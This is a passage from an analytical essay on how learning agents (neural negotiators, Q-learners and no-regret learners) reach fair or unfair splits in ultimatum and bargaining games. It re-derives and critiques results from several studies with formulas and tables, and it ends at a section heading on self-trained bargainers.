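Chang's scheduled opponents are easier to analyse because their offers depend only on time. By round t of T, the opponent has conceded a fraction (t/T)^(1/c) of what it could demand, where c is the concession factor. An opponent with c = 1 concedes steadily, one with c below 1 holds out until late in the game, and one with c above 1 gives up most of its demands early.

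If the agent's share rises in step with these concessions, accepting in round t is worth

U(t) = (t/T)^(1/c) · δᵗ.

Waiting improves the offer but shrinks the pie. The best time to accept is when the two effects cancel, which is easiest to find from the logarithm:

d/dt ln U = 1/(ct) + ln δ = 0, so t = −1/(c·ln δ).

If the best time is later than the deadline, the agent should wait for the last offer. Otherwise the length of the game doesn't matter. With c = 1, the best time is round 9.5 at δ = 0.9 and round 19.5 at δ = 0.95.

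The next table compares the formula with the errors Chang measured over 100 games. The best times are calculated with an assumed δ of 0.95, which reproduces the other figures Chang lists for these opponents.

| Concession factor c | Best time to accept | Agent's error in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 (deadline) | 3.95 |
| 0.95 | 20 (deadline) | 11.62 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 7.81 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 5.86 |
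| 3 | 6.5 | 4.99 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Most of the agent's errors are more than half of the best waiting time, though Chang describes it as accepting only "a little early". The errors tend to be largest where the payoff changes slowly around its peak, because waiting one more round then barely changes the reward.

Accepting early reduces the payoff less if the opponent first gives up the issues it values least. Chang's agent accepted such an opponent's offers after 5.7 rounds on average and earned 2.61. With c = 1 and δ = 0.94, the formula puts the best time to accept at round 16, but it ignores the order of concessions. This opponent gives up issue 3 first, so the agent gets half of its maximum value from the first sixth of the opponent's concessions. Taking this into account moves the best time to about round 9.5, when the payoff is 2.69, only about 3% more than the agent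 earned.

The agent also learned to wait when it made the offers, which meant proposing packages that the opponent would refuse until the later rounds. Without discounting, games lasted 15.1 rounds on average against the steady opponent and 16.9 against one with c = 0.3. Chang calls this exploitation because the agent profits from a schedule that the opponent can't change.

### Tit-for-tat opponents

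Tit-for-tat opponents respond to what the agent does. Chang used two versions of them, in games that could end only when the neural agent accepted an offer. The packages the agent offered could therefore affect the outcome only by changing the opponent's replies.

The first version, relative tit-for-tat, answers concessions with proportional concessions. Without discounting, the agent learned to demand all of issues 2 and 3, and its payoff rose above 3. The deals were wasteful because the opponent conceded the issue it valued most. An opponent that gives up all of issue 1 and then all of issue 2 is left with 1 point, while the agent gets 3. An even split would have given them 3 points each.

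Bayesian tit-for-tat measures how much the agent has conceded, gives up the same amount of its own payoff, and chooses the package that it estimates is best for the agent. By epoch 1450, the agent was reaching deals near the Nash solution in about four moves. Chang describes this as cooperation, but much of the deals' efficiency comes from the opponent, which is programmed to look for efficient trades.

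The opponent's design comes from *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013), which describes these three steps as a naive version that is "far too nice". The naive version would settle for half of its maximum payoff even when a better deal for both sides exists. The paper's own agent estimates the Nash solution and aims for it. That agent reached the final of a 2011 negotiation competition but was not among the top agents because it did not take enough advantage of opponents that conceded easily.

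In Chang's game, half of the opponent's maximum is 3, and an efficient deal that gives the opponent 3 leaves the agent with 5. The agent settles near 4, and discounting gives it a selfish reason to do so early instead of holding out for 5. At δ = 0.95, a payoff of 5 received five rounds later is worth only 3.87.

Chang defines exploitation as using an opponent's weaknesses, and cooperation as working with another agent towards fairer and more efficient results. The agent was trained to increase its own reward in both cases, but the opponents differed in what they would concede. The definition of cooperation combines fairness and efficiency, though a deal can have one without the other. For example, a 5–3 deal is efficient but unequal, while a 3–3 deal is equal but inefficient.

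To show that the agent cooperated in a stronger sense, we would need to know the most it could have earned against the same opponent. If that was about 4, the agent was doing the best it could for itself. If it could have earned more, incomplete learning would be a more likely explanation than restraint, because its reward did not depend on how well the other side did.

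## Two Q-learners that repeat the ultimatum game

The training rule for Chang's networks gave a refusal no credit for better offers in later games. Q-learning can give that credit if the same two agents keep meeting and the algorithm treats the next game as a consequence of the last. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng and colleagues had such pairs play the ultimatum game 100 million times. Agents that gave weight to future rewards and changed their estimates slowly usually ended up offering half, although each agent's only reward was its own payoff. The agents also always played the same partner and remembered what that partner last demanded. In a later experiment, fair offers disappeared when proposers lacked that memory, which counts against Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that self-interest is enough to explain fairness.

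### How the agents learn

The two agents take turns as proposer. In each round, the proposer picks an offer of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder picks a threshold from the same three numbers without seeing the offer.

The situation an agent faces, called the state, is the offer and threshold of the previous round. Three offers and three thresholds make nine states. For each role, the agent keeps a table with a value for every action in every state, 27 values in all. It takes the action with the highest value in the current state, except that with probability ε = 0.01 it explores by picking an action at random. After the round it updates the value of the action it took:

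Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(π + γ·max Q(s′, a′)).

Here π is the payoff, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the value of the best action in that state. The learning rate α sets how far the latest round overrides earlier experience, and γ is the learning discount. In the main runs α was 0.1 and γ was 0.9, and all the values started as random numbers between 0 and 1.

Suppose the last round combined a low offer with a low threshold. The responder values a threshold of 0.3 at 2.0 and a threshold of 0.5 at 1.9. It explores 0.5, the proposer offers 0.3 again, and the deal fails. The new state is an offer of 0.3 against a threshold of 0.5. If the proposer has often followed this state with an offer of half, the responder's best value there might be 4. The update then gives

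0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 4) = 2.07.

The responder earned nothing by refusing, but the value of refusing still rose above 2.0, the value of the lower threshold, so the responder will now demand half whenever it returns to the earlier state. With γ = 0.1, the value of refusing would have fallen to 1.75. In Roth and Erev's model, a rejection doesn't change any propensity.

Because the proposer and responder choose simultaneously, subgame perfection can't rule out a threshold of half as a non-credible threat. Every matching pair of offer and threshold, even 0.8 with 0.8, is an equilibrium of a single round. Zheng and colleagues treat the low offer with the low threshold as the rational outcome, which is correct for the ordinary game, where the responder sees the offer before answering. In their version, the advantage is weaker, because the low threshold is only guaranteed to earn no less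 than a higher one in any single round.

### From nine combinations to two

At first both agents choose almost at random. The next table gives the average payoff of each choice against a partner that picks all three options equally often.

| Choice | Average payoff as an offer | Average payoff as a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.233 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.433 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.267 |

The threshold of 0.8 disappears first because it accepts only one of the three offers. Proposers then have no reason to offer more than half, so the offer of 0.8 disappears too. Low offers to responders who demand half don't last either, since they never produce a deal. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every round ends in agreement, and three combinations remain: a fair offer with a fair threshold (fair–fair), a low offer with a low threshold (low–low), and a fair offer with a low threshold.

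A 0.5 offer with a low threshold does not last, because the proposer can cut its offer to 0.3 and still get a deal. The responder could prevent the cut by raising its threshold beforehand. But both thresholds earn it 0.5 in the current round, and each time it uses the low threshold, the value it has stored for that choice rises. It therefore tends to keep the low threshold, and the agents move to a low offer with a low threshold.

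In low–low, the responder can gain by demanding half. If the proposer raises its offer in reply, both agents earn steadily from then on and the pair settles in fair–fair. If the proposer keeps offering 0.3, the responder earns nothing until it returns to the low threshold, and the pair settles in low–low. Zheng and colleagues call this a branching process.

Fair–fair can still break down during this phase. A responder that receives half loses nothing by lowering its threshold, and the proposer can then offer less. Altruists undermine fair populations in the evolutionary model in the same way.

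Zheng and colleagues counted how often pairs moved from one state to another in 500 runs. Between about 90,000 and 2 million rounds, the main net flows were from fair offers with low thresholds to low–low, and from low–low to fair–fair. A weaker flow led from fair–fair back to fair offers with low thresholds. By round 23 million, almost all pairs stayed in fair–fair or low–low, with only a few transitions around the same loop.

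By then, exploration rarely changes what a pair does. A responder in low–low picks a higher threshold by chance only about once in 150 rounds, and the Q-values of the usual choices reflect a very long series of successful deals. The early rounds therefore determine where a pair ends up, although they still far outnumber the games that Chang's networks played, which was 3,000 at most.

### What the percentages count

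With a low offer of 0.1, nearly all choices ended up fair. The share of fair choices fell to about 80% when the low offer was 0.25 and to about half when it was 0.45. For the standard low offer of 0.3, *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of about 85%. The size of the high offer made little difference because agents abandoned it early. When it was close to half, they abandoned it later, and the share of fair choices was slightly lower.

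These are percentages of runs, so a fair share of 80% means that roughly 80 pairs in 100 almost always offer half and the other 20 almost always offer 0.3. The counts of consecutive states support this reading, because moves between fair–fair and low–low were very rare late in training. Such moves would be common if an agent mixed the two offers, or if one agent in a pair offered half and the other 0.3, since the agents alternate as proposers.

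Checking whether each run has settled would be more direct. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) has two Q-learners with one round of memory play a repeated game as competing firms. It stops a run only when the best action in every state has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. Zheng and colleagues instead measured behaviour after a fixed 100 million rounds.

Zheng and colleagues write that offers below 20% "will be rejected with a probability of 80%", in line with human experiments. The 80% is the share of responders whose threshold would exclude such an offer. In the settled runs, responders reject almost no offers, because those who demand half have partners who offer half. This matters for the comparison with people, who refused low offers that they had actually received in the experiments.

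### Patience and the size of the low offer

A smaller low offer leaves the responder less to lose from refusing and more to gain if the proposer gives in. Zheng and colleagues don't calculate how long refusing is worthwhile, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose the responder refuses k low offers and then receives half in every later round. Counting only its payoffs as responder, this is worth more than always accepting a low offer of l if

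γᵏ·0.5/(1 − γ) > l/(1 − γ), or γᵏ > 2l.

| Low offer | Refusals worth making at γ = 0.9 | γ needed for one refusal | Fair share at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Up to 15 | Above 0.2 | Nearly all |
| 0.25 | Up to 6 | Above 0.5 | About 80% |
| 0.45 | None (one breaks even) | Above 0.9 | About half |

The estimate has the right direction, but half the outcomes in the last row are fair even though the responder gains nothing by refusing. Some pairs probably reach fair–fair through their random starting values, helped by the early advantage of offering half. They then stay there because a proposer that lowers its offer gets no deal.

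With the standard low offer of 0.3, refusing once is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.6. This fits two results from Zheng and colleagues. For short-sighted learners with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, only low–low was stable, while at α = 0.12 and γ = 0.6, fair–fair and low–low were equally common. The match may be partly luck, because the estimate ignores the learning rate. But when Zheng and colleagues raised the low offer to 0.4, which raises the threshold for γ to 0.8, fairness did require learners that were more patient, and also slower to learn.

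A Q-learning responder can keep refusing low offers for as long as it estimates that refusing is worth more than accepting, and a higher discount factor γ gives more weight to later fair offers. Patience has the opposite effect in the repeated game of Mandal and colleagues. There, a responder that copies the proposer's previous choice refuses only the first low offer, so a longer game helps the proposer.

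### Forgetful learners and the proposer's boundary

With a high learning rate, a single round can mislead a Q-learner. At α = 0.9, each update discards 90% of the old value, so one failed deal can outweigh thousands of successful ones. Zheng and colleagues calculate when one failure makes a proposer give up low offers.

Suppose a pair has settled in low–low. The low offer brings the proposer 0.7 per round, so its value is 0.7/(1 − γ), which is 7 at γ = 0.9. The calculation puts the value of switching to fair offers at 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5. The responder now explores a threshold of 0.5, and the low offer fails. The payoff is zero, and the best action in the new state is a fair offer, worth 0.5/(1 − γ). The updated value of the low offer is

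(1 − α)·0.7/(1 − γ) + α·γ·0.5/(1 − γ).

The proposer is indifferent when this equals 0.5/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives

0.7 − 0.7α + 0.5αγ = 0.5, so α = 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5γ).

Above this learning rate, which is 0.8 at γ = 0.9, one failure makes the proposer switch. With α = 0.1, one failure lowers the value of the low offer from 7 to only 6.75, and it would take 16 failures in that state, with no successful low offer in between, to bring the value below 5. With α = 0.9, a single failure lowers the value from 7 to 4.75.

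In simulations with α = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the round after a low–low round combined a fair offer with a low threshold about 47% of the time, so proposers often gave responders 0.2 more than they needed to. Fair–fair, low–low and fair offers with low thresholds all survived, but the pairs kept moving between states and fairness was unstable. When the agents were both forgetful and short-sighted (α = 0.9, γ = 0.1), responders accepted anything and proposers chose their offers almost at random. Offers of 0.8 persisted only in this part of the parameter range.

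Zheng and colleagues present the formula in an analysis of when fairness is stable, and report that it agrees well with the simulations except when γ is close to 1. The agreement concerns the region where fair offers meet low thresholds. The formula does not predict whether a pair ends in fair–fair or low–low. At γ = 0.6 it gives α = 0.5, but the two outcomes were already equally common at α = 0.12. It also assumes that a proposer who switches to fair offers keeps making them. If the responder still accepts 0.3, the proposer can return to low offers after one round, so it loses only 0.2 by making a single fair offer.

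The same method gives no boundary for the responder. If a proposer in low–low explores an offer of half, the responder, with its low threshold, accepts and earns 0.5 instead of 0.3. This raises the value of the low threshold, so it does not lead the responder to demand more at any learning rate. The responder has to discover the benefit of a higher threshold by trying one, losing a deal and then receiving a better offer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on γ, so the proposer's boundary does not capture the difference between short-sighted and patient pairs.

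### Is self-interest enough?

Zheng and colleagues contrast their result with explanations that rely on outside factors such as reputation or population structure. Their agents don't copy successful neighbours or know what anyone else earns, but refusing an offer benefits a responder only because the same proposer returns and reacts to the refusal. Game theory already allows patient, selfish players to sustain many different splits, fair or unfair, in a repeated game. The state also works like a short-term reputation, because the proposer can see from it what the responder would last have accepted, even if the actual offer was higher.

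An early experiment by Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, suggests that memory strongly affects what agents learn to offer and accept. Their agents stored the average reward of each action. When neither agent remembered the previous round, offers fell below 10 units out of 63 in every run, and the responder almost always accepted. When both agents remembered the previous round, offers and acceptance thresholds met at 55 or 56 units out of 100 within 2,000 rounds.

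Besides memory, the two versions differed in how the responder set its threshold. In the second version, a responder that had just accepted an offer took that offer as its new threshold, and it chose a threshold freely only after a refusal. It therefore always refused a lower offer in the round after an acceptance. This rule could sustain offers at many levels, and Zhong and colleagues leave open why offers settled above half.

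They also tested a proposer without memory against thresholds that rotated through 40, 50 and 60. It settled on offering 60, its best fixed offer, which let it keep 40 every time. Offering 50 would have earned it about 33 on average, and offering 40 only 20. A proposer that remembered the previous threshold could have matched each one in turn and kept 50 on average.

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the same three options, learning rate and learning discount as Zheng and colleagues, but each agent kept one role throughout. (Zheng and colleagues had found that fixed or random roles gave much the same results as alternating ones.) When the agents cared only about their own payoffs and both could see the previous offer and threshold, about 85% of choices were fair. When the proposer could see only its own previous offer, but the responder could still see both choices, all pairs of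 these self-interested agents ended in low–low.

Refusals are much less effective when the proposer can't see the responder's previous threshold. A proposer that sees it can learn to offer half whenever that threshold was 0.5, so a single refusal may bring a better offer in the next round. If the proposer sees only its own previous offer, it is in the same state whether the responder accepted or refused. A refusal then affects later offers only by lowering the stored value of low offers, by at most a tenth each time. With a low offer of 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the responder gains from refusing only if the proposer switches to offering half after at most four refusals.

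In the ordinary game, the proposer learns whether the responder accepted but does not see the threshold. Zheng and colleagues give the proposer more information than that, and Zhang and colleagues give it less. The natural next test would use a state made of the last offer and the responder's answer. In a 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues call realistic states a core challenge for this kind of research and add that other models of learning may reproduce the same human behaviour.

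Zheng and colleagues placed 50 agents on a line, where each played with its two nearest neighbours, and over 80% of choices became fair. But every agent kept separate Q-tables for each neighbour, so the line was close to a row of independent two-player games. A larger group in which the same neighbours keep meeting therefore doesn't show how the agents would treat strangers.

The review also describes a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) of agents on a two-dimensional grid. The agents learned whether to raise, lower or keep their current offer and threshold, rather than choosing from fixed amounts. Two sensitivity factors controlled the size of the adjustments, and fairness increased when the factors were unequal. The agents were fairer than agents that imitated others, and were again fairest when they valued both past experience and future rewards. Grid neighbours also meet repeatedly, so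 the study supports the finding that patience increases fairness, but does not show that fairness can arise without a lasting partner.

### Rewarding fairness directly

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment gave the agents a second goal. Each agent kept one table for its payoff and another for fairness. The fairness table recorded a reward r whenever both sides earned the same amount in a round. To choose an action, the agent combined the two values:

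(1 − ω)·Q_payoff + ω·Q_fairness,

where ω is the weight on fairness. As ω rose, proposers moved from about 85% fair offers to nearly 100%. Responders changed direction twice, as these results for r = 0.2 show.

| Weight on fairness (ω) | Proposer's offers | Responder's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly 0.5, some 0.3 | Mostly 0.5, some 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Mostly 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Mostly 0.5 |
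| Close to 1 | 0.5 | All three about equally common |

At ω = 0.2 the agents behave much like purely selfish ones, and a responder needs a high threshold to get fair offers. Once ω passes about 0.3, a proposer no longer prefers to exploit a low threshold. The responder then receives half with either of the two lower thresholds, which differ in whether the responder accepts the occasional low offer that the proposer makes while exploring.

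The immediate rewards explain much of the second change. Accepting a stray offer of 0.3 adds (1 − ω)·0.3 to the responder's combined reward, and no fairness reward, since the proposer gets 0.7. Refusing leaves both sides with zero, which the model counts as equal, so it adds ω·r. Refusing is better when

ω·r > (1 − ω)·0.3, or ω > 0.3/(0.3 + r).

When r = 0.2, the responder's switch between mostly accepting and mostly refusing low offers occurs at ω = 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found in their simulations that the switch occurs at a lower ω when r is larger.

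Zhang and colleagues describe the responders at ω = 0.5 as forgiving and compare them with people in everyday life. In the model, though, these responders lose little by being willing to accept low offers, because their partners have their own reason to offer half. High thresholds return only because the model counts a failed deal as a fair result. The same rule explains the even mixture near ω = 1, where the responder is almost indifferent between sharing the pie equally and both sides getting nothing. If the fairness reward required a deal, responders would no longer have this reason to refuse.

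Zhang and colleagues also gave the fairness goal to the responder alone, while the proposer's reward was only its payoff and it observed only its own previous offer. Pairs still ended in low–low when r and ω were small, but as r and ω increased, offers and thresholds of half became almost universal. With r = 0.2 and ω = 0.8, for example, refusing an offer of 0.3 adds 0.16 to the responder's combined reward in that round, while accepting adds 0.06. The responder therefore earns more by refusing even if the next offer is no better, so it can keep refusing until the proposer learns that low offers are refused.

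## No-regret learners whose starting strategies decide the split

Q-learners start from random values and explore by chance, which makes it hard to say why one pair settles on 0.5 and another on 0.3. In *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, Kamp and Fish (2024) studied how deterministic learners converge. The split between these learners depends entirely on their starting strategies. They describe the game as a wage negotiation between a firm, which proposes first, and a job candidate. In one example, the same firm ends up giving one candidate almost nothing and another almost the whole pie, even though the candidates differ only in their starting strategies.

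### Regret and the learning rule

Suppose a responder receives 100 offers of 0.3 and refuses 40 of them. It earns 18, but a threshold of 0.3 in every game would have earned 30. The difference of 12 is its regret. In general, if u_t(s) is what strategy s would have earned against the opponent's actual move in game t, and s_t is the strategy the learner used, then

Regret(T) = max_s Σ u_t(s) − Σ u_t(s_t).

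An algorithm is no-regret if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of games T, so that its regret per game shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does.

Kamp and Fish used an algorithm called Follow the Regularized Leader. After each game, the learner works out what every available strategy would have earned in all games so far, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference point α. It then plays the strategy, or mixture of strategies, with the highest score:

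w(t + 1) = argmax_w [ w·Σu − ‖w − α‖_p^p / (pM) ].

Here w lists the probabilities of the strategies, and Σu lists their total earnings. The strategies lie on a grid of multiples of 1/D. M is the learning rate, and a larger M weakens the penalty, or regulariser. The number p determines how the penalty measures distance.

For their convergence results, Kamp and Fish set p = 1 and M above 2D. Every pure strategy other than the reference point then has the same penalty, 2/M. This is smaller than one grid step, so in the one-round game the reference point matters only when it has earned as much as the best alternative. The learner breaks any remaining tie by choosing the highest offer or threshold.

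### One round

Kamp and Fish prove that in the one-round game, play settles on the smallest of the proposer's initial offer, the responder's initial threshold and the responder's reference point. The result holds for all starting values and reference points on the grid other than 0 and 1.

On a grid of tenths, with an initial offer of 0.5, an initial threshold of 0.3 and a responder's reference point of 0.6, the theorem predicts a final offer of 0.3. The table shows how the learners play in this case when the proposer's reference point is 0.8. The last two columns give the total earnings, after each game, of the two choices that matter.

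| Game | Offer | Threshold | Offering 0.3 / 0.5 would have earned | Thresholds of 0.3 / 0.5 would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 / 2.5 | 2.1 / 1.5 |

After game 1, the proposer lowers its offer to 0.3, which would have been enough. Every threshold up to 0.5 would have earned the responder the same amount, so it picks the highest, 0.5, and game 2 ends without a deal. The responder then returns to a threshold of 0.3, the lowest offer so far, because that would have accepted both offers. The proposer goes back to offering half for two games, until the savings from always offering 0.3 would have outweighed the one lost deal. It then offers 0.3 again, the responder accepts, and neither side can improve.

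The responder would have done better with a higher initial threshold. At 0.9, the same pair settles on 0.5. But no threshold can raise the final offer above the proposer's first offer, so a proposer that starts at 1/D always keeps nearly everything. If all three numbers are drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 0.9, the final offer averages 0.28, and only about 8% of pairs end at exactly half.

The tie-breaking rule matters just as much. If the responder in the table had chosen the lowest tied threshold instead of the highest, the pair would have reached an offer of zero by game 5. An offer of zero is the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the ordinary ultimatum game, but here it would result from how the programmer chose to break ties.

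### Two rounds

In the two-round game, each side chooses two numbers in advance. The proposer chooses an opening offer a and a threshold b for the second round. The responder chooses a threshold r for the first round and a counter-offer m, which is the share the original proposer would get. Kamp and Fish prove that play converges to a Nash equilibrium if the starting numbers satisfy

1 − r ≥ δ·m and a > δ(1 − b).

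Under the first condition, the proposer does at least as well by meeting the responder's threshold as by waiting for the counter-offer. Under the second, the responder prefers taking the opening offer to making the smallest counter-offer the proposer would accept. The proof also requires each side's first-round reference point to be higher than the other side's first-round starting number, D to be above 1/(1 − δ), and M to be above 2D. The theorem does not give a formula for the split.

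In Kamp and Fish's example with δ = 0.9, the proposer starts with an opening offer of 0.5 and a second-round threshold above 0.44. If the responder starts with a threshold of 1/D and a counter-offer of 1, it would accept almost anything in the first round and give away the whole pie in the second, and the two settle on an offer of 1/D. If the responder instead starts with a threshold of (D − 1)/D and a counter-offer of almost nothing, they settle on (D − 1)/D. For D = 16, the agreed offers are 0.0625 and 0.9375.

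With the soft responder, play settles by the third game. The path with the tough responder is longer. The table works it out for D = 16, a proposer's second-round threshold of 0.5 and a counter-offer of 1/16. (Kamp and Fish set the counter-offer at 1/(0.9D), about 0.069. That value is slightly off the grid and would leave the proposer indifferent at the last step, with no reason to take it.)

| Games | Proposer's offer, then threshold | Responder's threshold, then counter-offer | Result (proposer, responder) |
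|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9375, 0.0625 | No deal |
| 2 | 0.9375, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.0625, 0.9375 |
| 3 | 0.4375, 0.0625 | 0.5, 1 | 0.9, 0 in round two |
| 4–5 | 0.4375, 0.0625 | 0.5, 0.0625 | 0.056, 0.844 in round two |
| 6–7 | 0.5, 0.0625 | 0.5, 0.0625 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 8–426 | 0.5, 0.0625 | 0.9375, 0.0625 | 0.056, 0.844 in round two |
| 427 onwards | 0.9375, 1 | 0.9375, 0.0625 | 0.0625, 0.9375 |

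The pair reaches an even split in game 6 and leaves it two games later. By then the proposer's second-round threshold is only 0.0625, so the responder can refuse half and get 0.844 instead. The threshold is that low because the proposer refused a counter-offer of 0.0625 in game 1 and got nothing, when accepting would have earned it slightly more. The proposer has no reason to raise the threshold in later games while it offers half. The last switch takes more than 400 games because the proposer gains only about 0.006 per game by switching.

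In a two-round game with δ = 0.9, the subgame-perfect opening offer is 0.9, which rounds up to 0.9375 on this grid. Backward induction therefore predicts the offer that looks extraordinarily generous, while the low offer, commonly read as rational, rests on a non-credible threat. The proposer facing the soft responder ends with a second-round threshold of 1, so it would refuse anything less than the whole remaining pie. The tie-breaking rule produced this threat, because all second-round thresholds earn the same while deals happen in the first round, and the learner then picks the highest.

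Kamp and Fish also simulated starting positions outside the theorem's conditions, with D = 16, M = 40 and 300 steps per run. In the main set, each side's two starting numbers took eight values between 1/16 and 15/16, giving 4,096 pairings. All reached a Nash equilibrium within the 300 steps, usually an unequal one. Proposers that started with high offers earned fairly similar amounts on average. Among those that started with low offers, earnings depended heavily on the second-round threshold, averaging less than half the pie when it was low and about half or more when it was high.

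### Choosing a threshold before seeing the offer

The responder in these games commits to a threshold before seeing the offer, as it does in the game Zheng and colleagues gave their Q-learners. In the one-round game, subgame perfection therefore can't rule out any outcome in which the offer equals the threshold. In game 2 of the one-round example, the responder refused 0.3 only because it had set its threshold at 0.5, expecting another fair offer. A selfish responder that saw the 0.3 offer before deciding would have accepted it.

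A learner that decides after seeing the offer may still not learn to accept everything. Suppose it records separately what accepting and refusing would have earned for each possible offer. Once it has received 0.3, accepting has the higher recorded payoff for that offer. For offers it has never received, the two records are equal, so the learner may keep planning to refuse them. If the proposer can see that plan, it has no reason to offer less.

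Kamp and Fish's learners have full feedback, which means they observe what every alternative would have earned and can therefore see each other's plans. From game 427 onwards in the two-round example, the responder never makes its counter-offer of 0.0625. The proposer still calculates after every game that a lower offer would have led to that counter-offer and earned it 0.056, so the threat of the counter-offer keeps the offer high. A proposer that observed only its own earnings would have to make a lower offer from time to time to learn what that would earn.

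Full feedback also makes learning much faster. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives upper bounds on regret, with and without full feedback, for algorithms that weight strategies exponentially by past earnings. With the 289 strategies of a two-round game at D = 16, the bounds guarantee an average regret below 0.05 after about 9,000 games with full feedback, but only after about 4.5 million when the learner sees just its own payoff. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual learning may be much quicker in both cases.

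In a follow-up, *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games* (Kamp, Liebman and Fish, 2025) made the two-round game sequential, so the responder saw the opening offer before answering, but kept full feedback about each side's complete plan. With offers in steps of one fifth and discount factors (δ) of 0.1, 0.55 and 0.9, all runs converged to approximate Nash equilibria. Some responders learned credible threats, refusing low opening offers because their counter-offer would earn more. Some proposers learned to threaten to refuse a counter-offer of 0.2, although accepting it would have been better than no deal. Non-credible threats can therefore persist even when the responder sees the offer, provided the learners observe plans as well as actions. The responder's highest payoff fell as δ fell, because a counter-offer is worth less when the pie shrinks faster.

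Agreement rates can't show whether such threats are credible, a point *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) makes about learners that take turns to propose and can veto each other's proposals. A better test is to place learners directly in situations they might otherwise avoid. One of the paper's experiments compared trained pairs that resumed learning in a punishment phase for 2,000 rounds with pairs that resumed in ordinary play.

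### Two versions of the algorithm

Kamp and Fish's no-regret guarantee and their convergence theorems apply to different versions of the algorithm. The guarantee uses p = 2, a grid that becomes finer, and a learning rate that shrinks as the planned number of games grows. It also assumes that the opponent's choices are not too finely spaced. The convergence theorems use p = 1 and a large learning rate, which force each learner to play one pure strategy at a time.

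A learner that never randomises can't be no-regret against every opponent, as Hartline proves for online learning in general. Suppose a responder can predict such a proposer's next offer, and sets its threshold at 0.5 when that offer is 0.1 and at 0.1 when it is 0.5. The proposer keeps switching between the two offers based on its records. It offers half in about 5 games out of 9, and the responder refuses its low offers in the rest. The proposer earns 0.28 per game on average, while always offering half would have earned 0.5. However long this continues, its average regret stays at about 0.22.

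Kamp, Liebman and Fish closed this gap for the one-round game. They prove that with p = 2 and a neutral reference point, which favors no strategy over another, the learners come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium and stay there, from any start. The learners can now mix, so the proof follows the highest threshold to which the responder still gives positive probability. Call it k/D, and let x be its probability. The proposer prefers offering k/D to offering one step less if

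1 − k/D > (1 − x)(1 − (k − 1)/D), or x > 1/(D − k + 1).

On a grid of tenths, a proposer should keep offering half as long as the responder would refuse 0.4 more than one time in six. Meanwhile, the responder learns from any lower offers to abandon its highest threshold. If its refusal rate for 0.4 falls below one in six, the proposer eventually lowers its offer and the process repeats one or more steps down. If the proposer stops making lower offers first, the responder has nothing left to learn from and the offer stays where it is. The outcome for Roth and Erev's reinforcement learners similarly depended on which side learned first.

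The theorem doesn't determine which split the learners reach, so the researchers simulated every pair of pure starting strategies under many settings. Responders got between 0.05 and 0.8 of the pie. With D = 30, a learning rate of 0.5 and a neutral reference point, they got between 0.13 and 0.33. With reference points of 1/6 for the proposer and 1/2 for the responder, most starting pairs led to an even split. When the learning rate was small, the starting strategies didn't matter, and every pair settled on the lower of the two reference points. Most responders got more than half only when the proposer's reference point was above half.

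The researchers also asked what would happen if both sides chose their starting strategies to get the best final split. In the neutral case, the responder could secure 0.2, whereas in the earlier version a proposer could take nearly everything by starting at the lowest offer. Kamp, Liebman and Fish suggest that such learning could help explain why people offer more than the minimum. The evidence for this is weak, because the predicted offer depends on reference points that nobody has measured in people.

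### What no regret implies about fairness

No-regret learners can settle on almost any split. When the offer matches the acceptance threshold, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, so regret per game goes to zero whether a pair settles on 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Play may also never settle. Hartline shows that the no-regret property constrains only the overall record of play, which can include endless cycles.

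Regret is also calculated with the opponent's actual offers held fixed, so a refusal gets no credit for leading to better offers later. The same is true of the training rule for Chang's networks. A responder that refuses 0.1 in every game has an average regret of 0.1, even if one more refusal would have led the proposer to offer half.

Requiring credible threats would not guarantee equal treatment either. Kamp and Fish analysed a market in which firms and candidates bargain without a deadline and can leave to find another partner. They found subgame-perfect equilibria in which equally skilled candidates receive very different wages. For example, if δ = 0.9, leaving preserves 40% of what an agent can expect from a new match, and the two groups of candidates are equally large, one group can get 71% of the pie on average and the other 8%. These payoffs persist because everyone's strategy correctly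 accounts for what the others would get by leaving.

When only one side learns, the side that doesn't adapt has the advantage. Hartline shows that a no-regret learner facing a fixed strategy ends up playing a best response to it. A no-regret responder will therefore learn to accept 0.1 from a proposer that always offers 0.1, and a no-regret proposer will learn to offer 0.9 to a responder that never takes less.

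## Self-trained bargainers facing other agents and people

Kamp and Fish's learners and Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners settled on different splits in different runs, and each split lasted because both partners had learned it. Two agents from different runs can therefore fail to agree with each other, even if each always reached agreement with its training partner. In the item-division game Deal or No Deal, however, an agent trained only in self-play earned more when bargaining with people than with a copy of itself.

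### When two conventions meet

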